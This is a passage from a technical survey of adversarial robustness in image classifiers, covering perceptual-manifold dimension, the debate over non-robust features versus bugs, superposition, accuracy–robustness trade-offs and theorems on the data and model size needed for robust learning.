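Attacks on high-resolution images need a much smaller change to each pixel value, which makes them harder to see. The team's measure, the mean squared change, fell by a factor of between 6 and 23. But the total distance rose, because there are 39 times as many values to change. If the classes had a fixed peak density, the hypercube theorem would guarantee attacks at a fixed total distance, and the mean squared change would fall by a factor of about 39. The measured fall is smaller than that.

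A more robust rule exists for the high-resolution images than training at that resolution found, so the images themselves do not make this trend inevitable. Someone could classify a 256×256 image by averaging it down to 64×64 and passing the result to the 64×64 network. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per pixel value as against the 64×64 network alone. For seeds, that is about 6.6 steps, whereas 2.2 were enough against the best network trained at 256×256. However, this method would typically make more mistakes on unaltered images, as the low-resolution networks do.

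So dimension matters for trained networks, but this does not show that the geometry of the data causes their vulnerability. Networks may instead use faint details that only high-resolution images contain, or, as Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014, they may add up tiny changes across more input values.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied attacks that force one chosen wrong label. They proved that in a high-dimensional cube this should take hardly more distortion than forcing any wrong label, but the proof depends on the same limit on density that their measurements contradict. In their tests, forcing a chosen label multiplied the mean squared change for seeds by 3.8 at 64×64 and 2.3 at 400×400. For the AI-generated pictures, the factor was slightly higher at 400×400 than at 64×64.

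### The images a network is confident about

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) apply the geometric approach to the network instead of the data. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. They hypothesize that this set fills so much of image space that every image is close to it, whatever the image shows.

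To sample the set, they start with random noise, change the pixels in whatever direction raises the probability of the class, and stop when it passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of a large number of samples with the *participation ratio*,

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of their main directions. If the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$.

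The ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A different estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, which has more detailed photographs, the ratio for an ordinary network was over 130,000 out of 150,528.

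The team then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust, and their perceptual manifolds were further from random noise. Most samples looked like static, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. These came from classes with some of the lowest ratios.

A toy model connects dimension to distance. Suppose the perceptual manifold is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in a cube with $D$ dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to it is roughly

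$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid is flat. Each contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. The second term is how far the point lies outside the ellipsoid in the remaining directions. With 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

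The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value moves an image by only 1.7, while a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7. For a network with $d = 250$, the predicted distance is about 22, more than twelve times what the 8/255 limit allows. Yet attacks within that limit succeed on more than a quarter of images against the most robust networks.

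Salvatore and colleagues' method of estimating dimension also has a problem. Their samples start as noise that varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network is fragile, a small change is enough to reach 90% confidence, so the finished samples are still mostly the original noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly what the team found for the ordinary network. In a robust network, the samples have to change more and take on more shared structure, which would lower the ratio. Dimension and robustness may therefore be correlated partly because both depend on how much an input has to change before the network becomes confident. This explanation fits the result for CLIP, a network that matches images to text, whose ratio was about the same for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

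The 90% threshold also affects ordinary and robust networks differently. Ordinary networks often give the correct label a probability of 95% or more, but robust ones typically give it only 60–70% on test images they get right. So an ordinary network's perceptual manifold includes many typical photographs, while a robust network's is a more extreme set that excludes most of them. This could account for some of the difference in dimension.

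*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with two of the same authors, found the opposite relationship. It took random flat slices through image space and searched each slice for an image that the network confidently assigned to a given class. If slices of dimension $k$ are just large enough to contain one, the class region has an effective dimension of about $D - k$. This was above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class, but the class regions had higher dimensions in networks that were more accurate and coped better with corrupted images. Coping with corruption is different from resisting an attacker, so the two studies do not strictly contradict each other, but they do show that a lower dimension does not indicate a better network on every measure.

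Testing whether dimension causes vulnerability would require lowering the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold without adversarial training, then checking whether its robust accuracy rose. Salvatore and colleagues instead compared existing networks, none of which had been trained to have a low dimension, so adversarial training could have changed both the dimension and the robust accuracy. They also argue that a network's perceptual manifold must become as low-dimensional as a person's, but they estimate the human one from photographs, which are only some of the images people can recognise. People can also recognise a dog through faint noise, and a robust classifier must do the same. Because that noise can vary in every direction, the classifier's "dog" region cannot literally have only 20 dimensions.

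The study covers only neural networks, so its results do not extend to every possible learner. Even among these networks, the participation ratio for the same ten classes ranges from about 250 to 3,060, so it depends heavily on a network's design and training.

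## Do adversarial examples exploit real but fragile features of the data?

Concentration of measure explains little of the measured weakness of image classifiers, so much of the cause probably lies in what networks learn from their training data. They may be learning real differences between classes. For example, photographs of cats might share faint pixel patterns, invisible to people, that photographs of dogs lack and an attacker can reverse.

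### Useful features and fragile ones

Ilyas and colleagues make this idea precise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

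The product is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature agrees with the label on average. A feature is *$\gamma$-robustly useful* if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst change $\delta$ in the allowed set $\Delta$ to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Suppose a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.3. If an attacker can lower the agreement by 0.1 on every input, 0.2 remains and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average becomes −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong label on average and is non-robust.

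If non-robust features cause adversarial examples, networks trained separately on similar data should learn many of the same ones, so attacks on one network should often work on another. Changing the training data should also change a network's vulnerability, even if the training method stays the same. And whether a feature counts as fragile should depend on how much the attacker is allowed to change the input, a limit that people set.

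### Removing the fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues tested the second prediction by trying to remove the fragile features from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network, which presumably relied mostly on robust features, and recorded each training image's activations in the last layer before the output. Then they adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave the resulting image the original's label. Any feature the robust network did not use should still reflect the random starting image, which makes it useless for predicting the label.

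They trained an ordinary network on these images and tested it on unaltered and attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. As a control, they built a second set of images the same way, using an ordinary network. The attack budgets in the table are straight-line distances, and a budget of 0.5 allows a typical change of about 2.3 brightness steps per pixel value.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
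|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget, without any attacks during training. The control set gave almost no robustness, so the procedure alone does not explain the gain.

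The gain doesn't extend to larger attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a robust accuracy of about 12% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, when each pixel value can change by up to 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the straight-line change to an image can be more than three times the largest in the table. The original finding holds for small attacks, but nobody has distilled the full robustness of an adversarially trained network into a set of images.

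### Learning from images that all look mislabelled

The best-known experiment by Ilyas and colleagues asks whether the patterns that attackers add can teach a network anything about real photographs.

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target label and changed the image by at most 0.5 in straight-line distance so that the network gave that label.
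3. They relabelled the image with the target. A dog altered to produce the answer "frog" still looks like a dog, but its label is now "frog".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

When the targets were random, a person would see no connection between the training images and their labels. The new network still classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet it reached 87.9%.

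Random targets allow another explanation, because an attack also nudges robust features slightly towards the target, perhaps making a dog slightly more cat-shaped, and a network might learn from these nudges. Gabriel Goh showed that such leakage occurs. Ilyas and colleagues had already avoided this problem in another version of the experiment, in which every class has a fixed target, so that every altered dog is labelled "frog". A network that relied on the visible animal would learn to call dogs frogs and would get almost every real photograph wrong. Instead, the new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test photographs and the target label for only 16.2%. When the team generated the alterations with an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, with 5.8% of photographs given the correct label and 65.5% given the target label.

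Others have repeated the fixed-target experiment with lower but clearly positive results. Crawford and colleagues got 33.4% accuracy. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, got 33.2% with a straight-line budget and 23.7% with a per-pixel one. In the per-pixel case, the new network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time, more often than the correct one. So the evidence that attacks contain useful patterns is solid, but whether a network relies on them more than on visible content depends on the set-up.

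Could the new network simply be copying the old one? Eric Wallace raised this possibility in a published discussion of the paper. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that the experiment works across different network designs, so the new network can't be copying parameters. If it copies features instead, those features must be useful on real photographs, or copying them would not produce correct answers there.­

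The transfer of attacks between networks is also consistent with this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other network designs on the fixed-target images made from one network. When trained in the ordinary way instead, the designs that had learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks computed for the first network. This would be expected if both results depend on how much a design learns the same fragile features.

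### Attacks that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that other adversarial examples contain no such features. He searched for changes that made one network give a chosen wrong label while ten others, trained from different random starting points, kept giving the right one. With changes limited to 8/255, the search succeeded against the chosen network for 98.6% of images, but only 0.8% of the attacks fooled a newly trained network. The standard attack, which takes many small steps toward the target label, fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time.

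When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his non-transferring attacks, the new network got 2.5% of real photographs right and gave the shifted label to 75.9%. It had learned only the visible content. He calls such attacks "bugs", meaning faults of one network rather than properties of the data.

He also built a task in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple rule resists changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. But a network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

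Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so removing every bug would still leave networks vulnerable. They add that Nakkiran's attacks don't transfer to other networks and that networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary data, which strengthens the link between the two properties.

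Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. He argues that every data distribution has non-robust features under the formal definition, because any robust feature can be given an extra term that is zero on real inputs but changes sharply just beside them. The resulting feature is equally useful and completely fragile, although the data have no weakness. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their formulas allow similar features, which combine a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. They answer that such features could not produce the fixed-target result, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn the wrong labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the definition, and it is safest to use "non-robust feature" to mean whatever the experiment transfers.

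### What share of attacks are bugs?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often ordinary attacks rely on each weakness. For each attacked network, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting point, and compared the four networks' average output before and after the attack. They divided the change by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack hardly affected the other networks, which suggests a bug. A score of 1 means it changed their output as much as replacing the picture with one from the other class.

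The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.1. Sharpness-aware training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after small changes to the parameters themselves.

| Budget per pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
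| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

The cut-off matters a lot. At 1/255, only 23.1% of attacks on the ordinary network scored below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds.

These shares also cover only the adversarial examples that one attack method finds, not all that exist. At 8/255, almost none of the standard attack's examples were bugs, but Nakkiran searched for bugs at the same budget and found them for nearly every image. A larger budget lets the standard attack alter shared features, and it usually does.

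The two weaknesses respond differently to changes in training, which is better evidence that they are separate. Sharpness-aware training greatly reduced the share of bugs at small perturbation budgets, but altering the features shared by the other networks still took a change of about 3 brightness steps per pixel value, as it did with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised that to about 13.

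The score can be misleading because the four comparison networks have the same design and training method as the victim. If that design always produces a certain fault, all five networks will have it, and it will look like a feature of the data.

### Useful to which learner?

Li and colleagues question whether the fragile features are useful in any deeper sense. They built robust and non-robust image sets with the last-layer procedure and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, the network first learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, or removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's activations and compared its accuracy with the accuracy reached when a network was trained the same way on ordinary photographs.

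On CIFAR-10, the robust set retained at least 79% of ordinary accuracy with every method, while the non-robust set retained as little as 31%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the minimums were 67% and 13%, although the non-robust set retained 65% with ordinary labelled training. Attacks transferred well between different designs trained with labels but poorly between methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one way of learning, not "real" features.

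This result is a reason to doubt that every learner will use fragile features, but not that they exist. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, which does not depend on the learning method. A method that ignores labels and fills in missing patches gains little from a faint pattern that only helps predict the label. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed that some features might be learnable only by certain designs. The result does limit the prediction about transfer, because networks must share a way of learning as well as a source of data for adversarial examples to transfer between them.

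### Fragments of visible patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many fragile features are small pieces of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than alien statistical quirks. A network that reacts strongly to a small piece is easy to fool, because a small perturbation is enough to change that piece.

To test this, they trained networks on relabelled images, from which only fragile features should be learnable. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from a robust network's activations, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance. With random targets, accuracy on most of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets was 21–23%, compared with 10% for chance. With fixed targets, which should push accuracy below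 chance, it was 11–14%.

The margins are small, and the rebuilt images may still contain some non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on such images rely on non-robust features, so some of the accuracy may come from these remnants rather than from shared patterns. But they draw the same general conclusion as Springer and colleagues, that robust features are partly built out of fragile ones, which would explain why nobody has fully separated the two.

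### Too many concepts in too few dimensions

Another explanation attributes the fragility to how a network stores features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. If a feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and an attacker activates each of those by 0.1, the total effect on the feature is $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, as much as if it were fully present. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the overlaps usually do little harm.

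Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks that had to identify the class with the most evidence in the input. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those calculated from the overlaps between features. When correlations in the training data forced every network to arrange its features in nearly the same way, 98% of attacks transferred between networks, compared with 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

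So transfer alone does not prove that an attack alters a fragile feature of the data. Two networks can share a weakness because similar data led them to store robust concepts in the same overlapping way.

The evidence from real image networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues compressed the last layer of a CIFAR-10 vision transformer into two dimensions for ten classes, and the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

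Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In their toy networks, more superposition generally went with more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. They found indirect signs that it also reduced superposition in a standard image network, but they couldn't change superposition there to test whether robustness followed. They attribute the relabelling result to attacks that activate combinations of useful circuits. This explanation keeps the central finding of Ilyas and colleagues, that attacks contain information about real classes, but places the fragility in the network instead of the photographs.

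### When accuracy and robustness pull apart

If fragile features are useful, a model that ignores them should be less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial task. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features follows a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

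With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ moves that mean from +0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The same attack is too small to reverse the sign of the strong feature, which would take a change of more than 1.

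No cleverer rule can escape. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of inputs. A rule with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of those, so at least four times in five it must follow the weak features when the two disagree. The attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of inputs by reversing the weak features, and the rule will then usually be wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$. In general, a rule with ordinary accuracy $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

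$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

More data would not help, since the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. (Robust learning may also need more examples, which is a separate problem.)

The trade-off disappears if the strong feature is always right, because a rule can then rely on that feature alone. It also nearly disappears if the budget is small. With a budget of 0.01 instead of 0.06, averaging the weak features still gives the right answer 97.7% of the time under attack.

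It also depends on how a successful attack is defined. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this task does not produce proper adversarial examples. By the numbers above, a typical input after the attack has a strong feature of +1 and 10,000 weak features that average −0.03. Among unattacked inputs with those values, the label −1 is more than three million times as common as +1. So −1 is almost certainly the right label for the altered input, even though the original input's label was +1. Photographs are different, because people still see a dog in the altered picture.

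*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the trade-off need not apply to photographs. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two images with different labels differ by at least 54 brightness steps in some pixel value, while the usual attacker can change each value by only 8. If classes are at least $2r$ apart, a rule that labels each input by the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than $r$. This rule is much like the classifier that Pal and colleagues describe for strongly localized classes.

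This proves that a robust rule exists for those images, but the result is weak because two different photographs almost always differ a lot in at least one pixel value, and most would still do so if the labels were random. The rule also requires knowing where each class lies, including images nobody has collected.

Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to current training methods, which fit attacked training images much better than attacked test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for some methods and improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images. Tsipras and colleagues found that the loss also depends on the amount of data, and that adversarial training on small samples of MNIST digits raised ordinary accuracy. The loss seen in practice is therefore not good evidence of an unavoidable trade-off.

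### Fragile by whose measure?

The perturbation budget determines which features count as fragile, as a task with two measurements shows. The first measurement averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each measurement's mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the two are equally informative. The best rule uses both and is right 99.8% of the time.

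An attacker who can move an input a straight-line distance of 0.2 can push the second measurement from +0.1 to −0.1, which cuts the accuracy of the rule that uses both measurements to about 50%. A rule that uses only the first measurement is right 97.7% of the time without an attack and 94.5% of the time under this one. If the attacker can instead change each measurement by half its standard deviation, the two measurements are equally fragile, and the rule that uses both is still right 98.3% of the time.

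Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version for normally distributed classes, where the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance used to measure the attacker's changes and the natural scale of the data. They call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon for this reason. People set attack limits that allow changes they can't see, but the labels don't mark those changes as unimportant. Adversarial training gives the model that information.

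### Agents trained by reinforcement

No one seems to have published a version of the relabelling experiment for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards for their actions. Researchers would alter an agent's observations until it chose a wrong action, label that action as correct, and train a new agent on the results. If the new agent acted well on unaltered observations, the alterations must have contained useful features.

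The closest work is *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021). An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment in which an agent acts. The paper reports that small changes in certain directions strongly affect agents' decisions, and that these directions are shared across situations, environments, training algorithms and network designs. Adversarially trained agents share them too. The paper interprets these directions as non-robust features learned from the environments.

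That interpretation goes further than the evidence. A non-robust feature has to help an agent choose well on ordinary observations, and an agent's sensitivity to a direction does not show that the direction helps. Nakkiran's bugs also strongly affect a network's output, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about real photographs.

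## Can a robust rule exist and still be out of reach of learning?

A rule that used only robust features would resist attack, but several theorems describe tasks where such a rule exists and training cannot find it. The learner may have too few examples, too few parameters or too little computing time, or it may have to return a rule of a particular form. More data removes some of these obstacles, and a different kind of algorithm removes others.

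### Too few examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares how many examples a learner needs for accuracy and for robustness on the same simple task. The two classes are clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, one centred on an unknown point $\theta$ and the other on $-\theta$. Each input is its class's centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate.

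Suppose that $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 6$ and every coordinate of $\theta$ is +1 or −1. A learner sees one example, multiplies it by its label (+1 or −1) and uses the result, $w$, as its estimate of $\theta$. It labels a new input $x$ by the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Each $w_i$ is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels in the sum. For a new input from the positive class, the parts of the sum that come from $\theta$ add up to 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the sign is right 99.7% of the time.

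An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.3 pushes each one against the sign of its weight. The sizes of the weights add up to about 48,500, so the attack lowers the sum by about 14,600. The sum's average falls to −4,600 and accuracy to about 11%. Yet using $\theta$ itself as the weights gives a robust rule. Their sizes add up to only 10,000, so the same attack lowers the sum by 3,000, and the remaining 7,000 is more than eleven times the noise.

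The one-example rule is fragile because noise inflates its weights, and averaging more examples shrinks them. The table shows roughly how many examples the averaging rule needs when the noise grows with the fourth root of the dimension.

| Dimensions | Noise per coordinate | Examples for 99.7% ordinary accuracy | Examples for 99.7% robust accuracy, budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
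| 1,000,000 | 19 | 1 | 34 |
| 100,000,000 | 60 | 1 | 250 |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with noise of this order, about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough for robustness to perturbations of up to $\varepsilon$ per coordinate, and that no learner can achieve this with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$.

The idea behind the lower bound is visible in a single coordinate. Suppose nature draws $\theta$ from a standard bell curve, and $\bar z$ is the average of $n$ examples after each is multiplied by its label. The learner's best estimate of $\theta$ is then

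$$\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$$

If $\sigma = 6$ and the only example is 7.4, the estimate is $7.4/37 = 0.2$. Given what the learner knows, the next positive input follows a bell curve centred on 0.2, and the next negative input follows one of equal width centred on −0.2. The attacker subtracts 0.2 from positive inputs and adds 0.2 to negative ones. This centres both curves on 0, so every rule is right half the time.

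In $d$ dimensions, the attacker has to do this in every coordinate, so the budget must cover the largest estimate. A typical estimate has size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ times that. Setting the product equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $n \approx \varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(2\ln d)$. Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$, this is the lower bound. In the last row of the table, no learner with seven examples can average more than about 50% robust accuracy. In the first row, the bound is too weak to rule out that one example is enough.

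This theorem covers every learner that starts out knowing nothing about $\theta$, regardless of its computing power. The attacker needs to see only the training data, not the learned rule. The theorem rules out learning a robust rule only from this much data. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm with suitable built-in knowledge could do better, and that real images may be less noisy than the model's data.

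The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class only slightly more often than not. A change smaller than 1 cannot reverse a sign, so a rule that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes the attack. With this rule, one example is again enough for both accuracy and robustness. Rules that add up weighted coordinates without rounding still need many more examples. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to networks greatly reduced the number of training images they needed for robustness. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

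Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. As the subsets grew, ordinary accuracy stopped rising much sooner than robust accuracy did. A shortage of data could also explain why adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks do much better on attacked training images than on attacked test images, although a poor learning method could produce the same gap.

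### Examples that never settle the question

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which extra examples do not help. The inputs are strings of bits, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. In the training distribution those two bits are always equal, so both rules fit every example. If the attacker flips the first bit, the rules disagree, and any answer the learner gives is wrong under one of them. When the true rule is chosen at random, the learner's robust accuracy is at most 50% on average, although its ordinary accuracy can be 100%.

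They extend this to nearly every class of rules. Suppose a learner must cope with any distribution of inputs, and its number of examples grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of bits. Even with unlimited computing time, it cannot robustly learn any class against even one flipped bit, unless the class is trivial, meaning that it has at most two rules and they disagree on every input.

The result depends on the error-region definition, which uses the altered input's true label. Suppose the first *three* bits always agree in ordinary inputs, and an attacker flips one of them. A majority vote of the three recovers their original value, so it is perfectly robust under the corrupted-instance definition, which uses the original label. Under the error-region definition, if the true rule is "first bit", the vote fails whenever the attacker flips that bit. The training data contain no information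 about such inputs, so we can infer little from this failure about a learner that must recover the original label after a small change.

The same problem arises with less contrived distributions. Gourdeau and colleagues also study *monotone conjunctions*, rules that answer yes only if every bit in some chosen set is 1, with all inputs equally likely. If the set has 40 bits, only about one input in a trillion gets a yes, so a billion training examples will almost certainly all be labelled no and will reveal nothing about which 40 bits matter. But a typical input already has about 20 of those bits set to 1, so an attacker who can flip 25 bits can usually set the rest to 1 and change the correct answer to yes. The learner cannot tell where that change should happen.

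A learner can succeed with a reasonable number of random examples if the attacker may flip a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, but not if the number of flips grows any faster. The geometric theorems concern an attacker who can flip about $\sqrt n$ bits, but they apply to any rule that makes errors, whether or not it was learned.

This limit does not apply to a learner that can choose inputs and request their labels. To test whether a bit belongs to the conjunction, the learner can set that bit to 0 and all others to 1. If the label is negative, the bit belongs, so the learner can find the whole rule with $n$ queries. "Impossible" here means impossible from a feasible number of random examples.

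### A rule of the wrong form

Learning from examples looks much more promising under the corrupted-instance definition. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, measure the richness of a class of rules by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of points to which the rules can give every possible combination of labels. In ordinary learning with two labels, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The learner can then just return the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training examples.

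A learner is *proper* if it always returns a rule from the class and *improper* if it may return a rule outside it. Montasser and colleagues prove that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, meaning that enough examples bring the learner's robust accuracy close to that of the best rule in the class. But for some classes, only an improper learner can achieve this.

Their counterexample uses points that are all labelled "plus" and are so far apart that an attacker cannot turn one into another. Each rule in the class labels nearly every input "plus" but has flaws, which are individual inputs that it labels "minus" and that an attacker can reach from some of the points. No two rules share a flaw, so the rules cannot give any two inputs all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is at most 1.

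A proper learner must pick a rule from the class. It can pick one with no flaws near the points it has seen, but it has no way to determine which of these rules are also safe near the points it hasn't seen. For any fixed number of examples, Montasser and colleagues construct a class of this kind and a distribution for which, with probability at least one in seven, attacks on the learned rule succeed for more than an eighth of inputs, even though some rule in the class is perfectly robust. They then combine these classes into a single class for which no number of examples is enough for any proper learner.

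An improper learner can take a majority vote of any three such rules, and the vote has no flaw because no two of the rules share one. Similarly, the general method finds rules that are robust on small subsets of the training examples, then combines them so that more than half classify every permitted alteration of every training example correctly. The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. For *halfspaces*, rules that divide the space with a flat cut, it grows only about as fast as the square of the dimension.

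The impossibility therefore holds for proper learners even with unlimited data and computing time, but not for improper ones. It's unclear whether this matters for neural networks. Adversarial training is proper in the sense that it returns one network of a fixed design, but a majority vote of several networks is itself a larger network, so a large enough design could represent the vote. There is also no evidence that image networks resemble a class of rules with carefully separated flaws.

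### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect robustness to the size of a model. They measure fragility by the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the fastest rate at which the model's numerical output changes as its input moves. If $L$ is small, a small change to the input can never change the output much. For a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions closely enough, they prove that, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

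$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model with about $n$ parameters can fit $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, but its Lipschitz constant $L$ must then be at least about $\sqrt d$. Keeping $L$ from growing with $d$ takes about $nd$ parameters.

The law has three conditions.

- **Noisy labels.** The labels must contain some randomness, and the model must fit its training data more closely than that randomness would allow if the model knew only the true pattern. If each label is +1 or −1 and a random 10% are flipped, the best possible predictor has a mean squared error of 0.36. A training error clearly below 0.36 means that the model has memorised some of the flips.
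- **Isoperimetry.** The inputs must come from a distribution on which every function with a modest Lipschitz constant stays close to its average almost everywhere, or from a mixture of such distributions. This is a form of concentration of measure.
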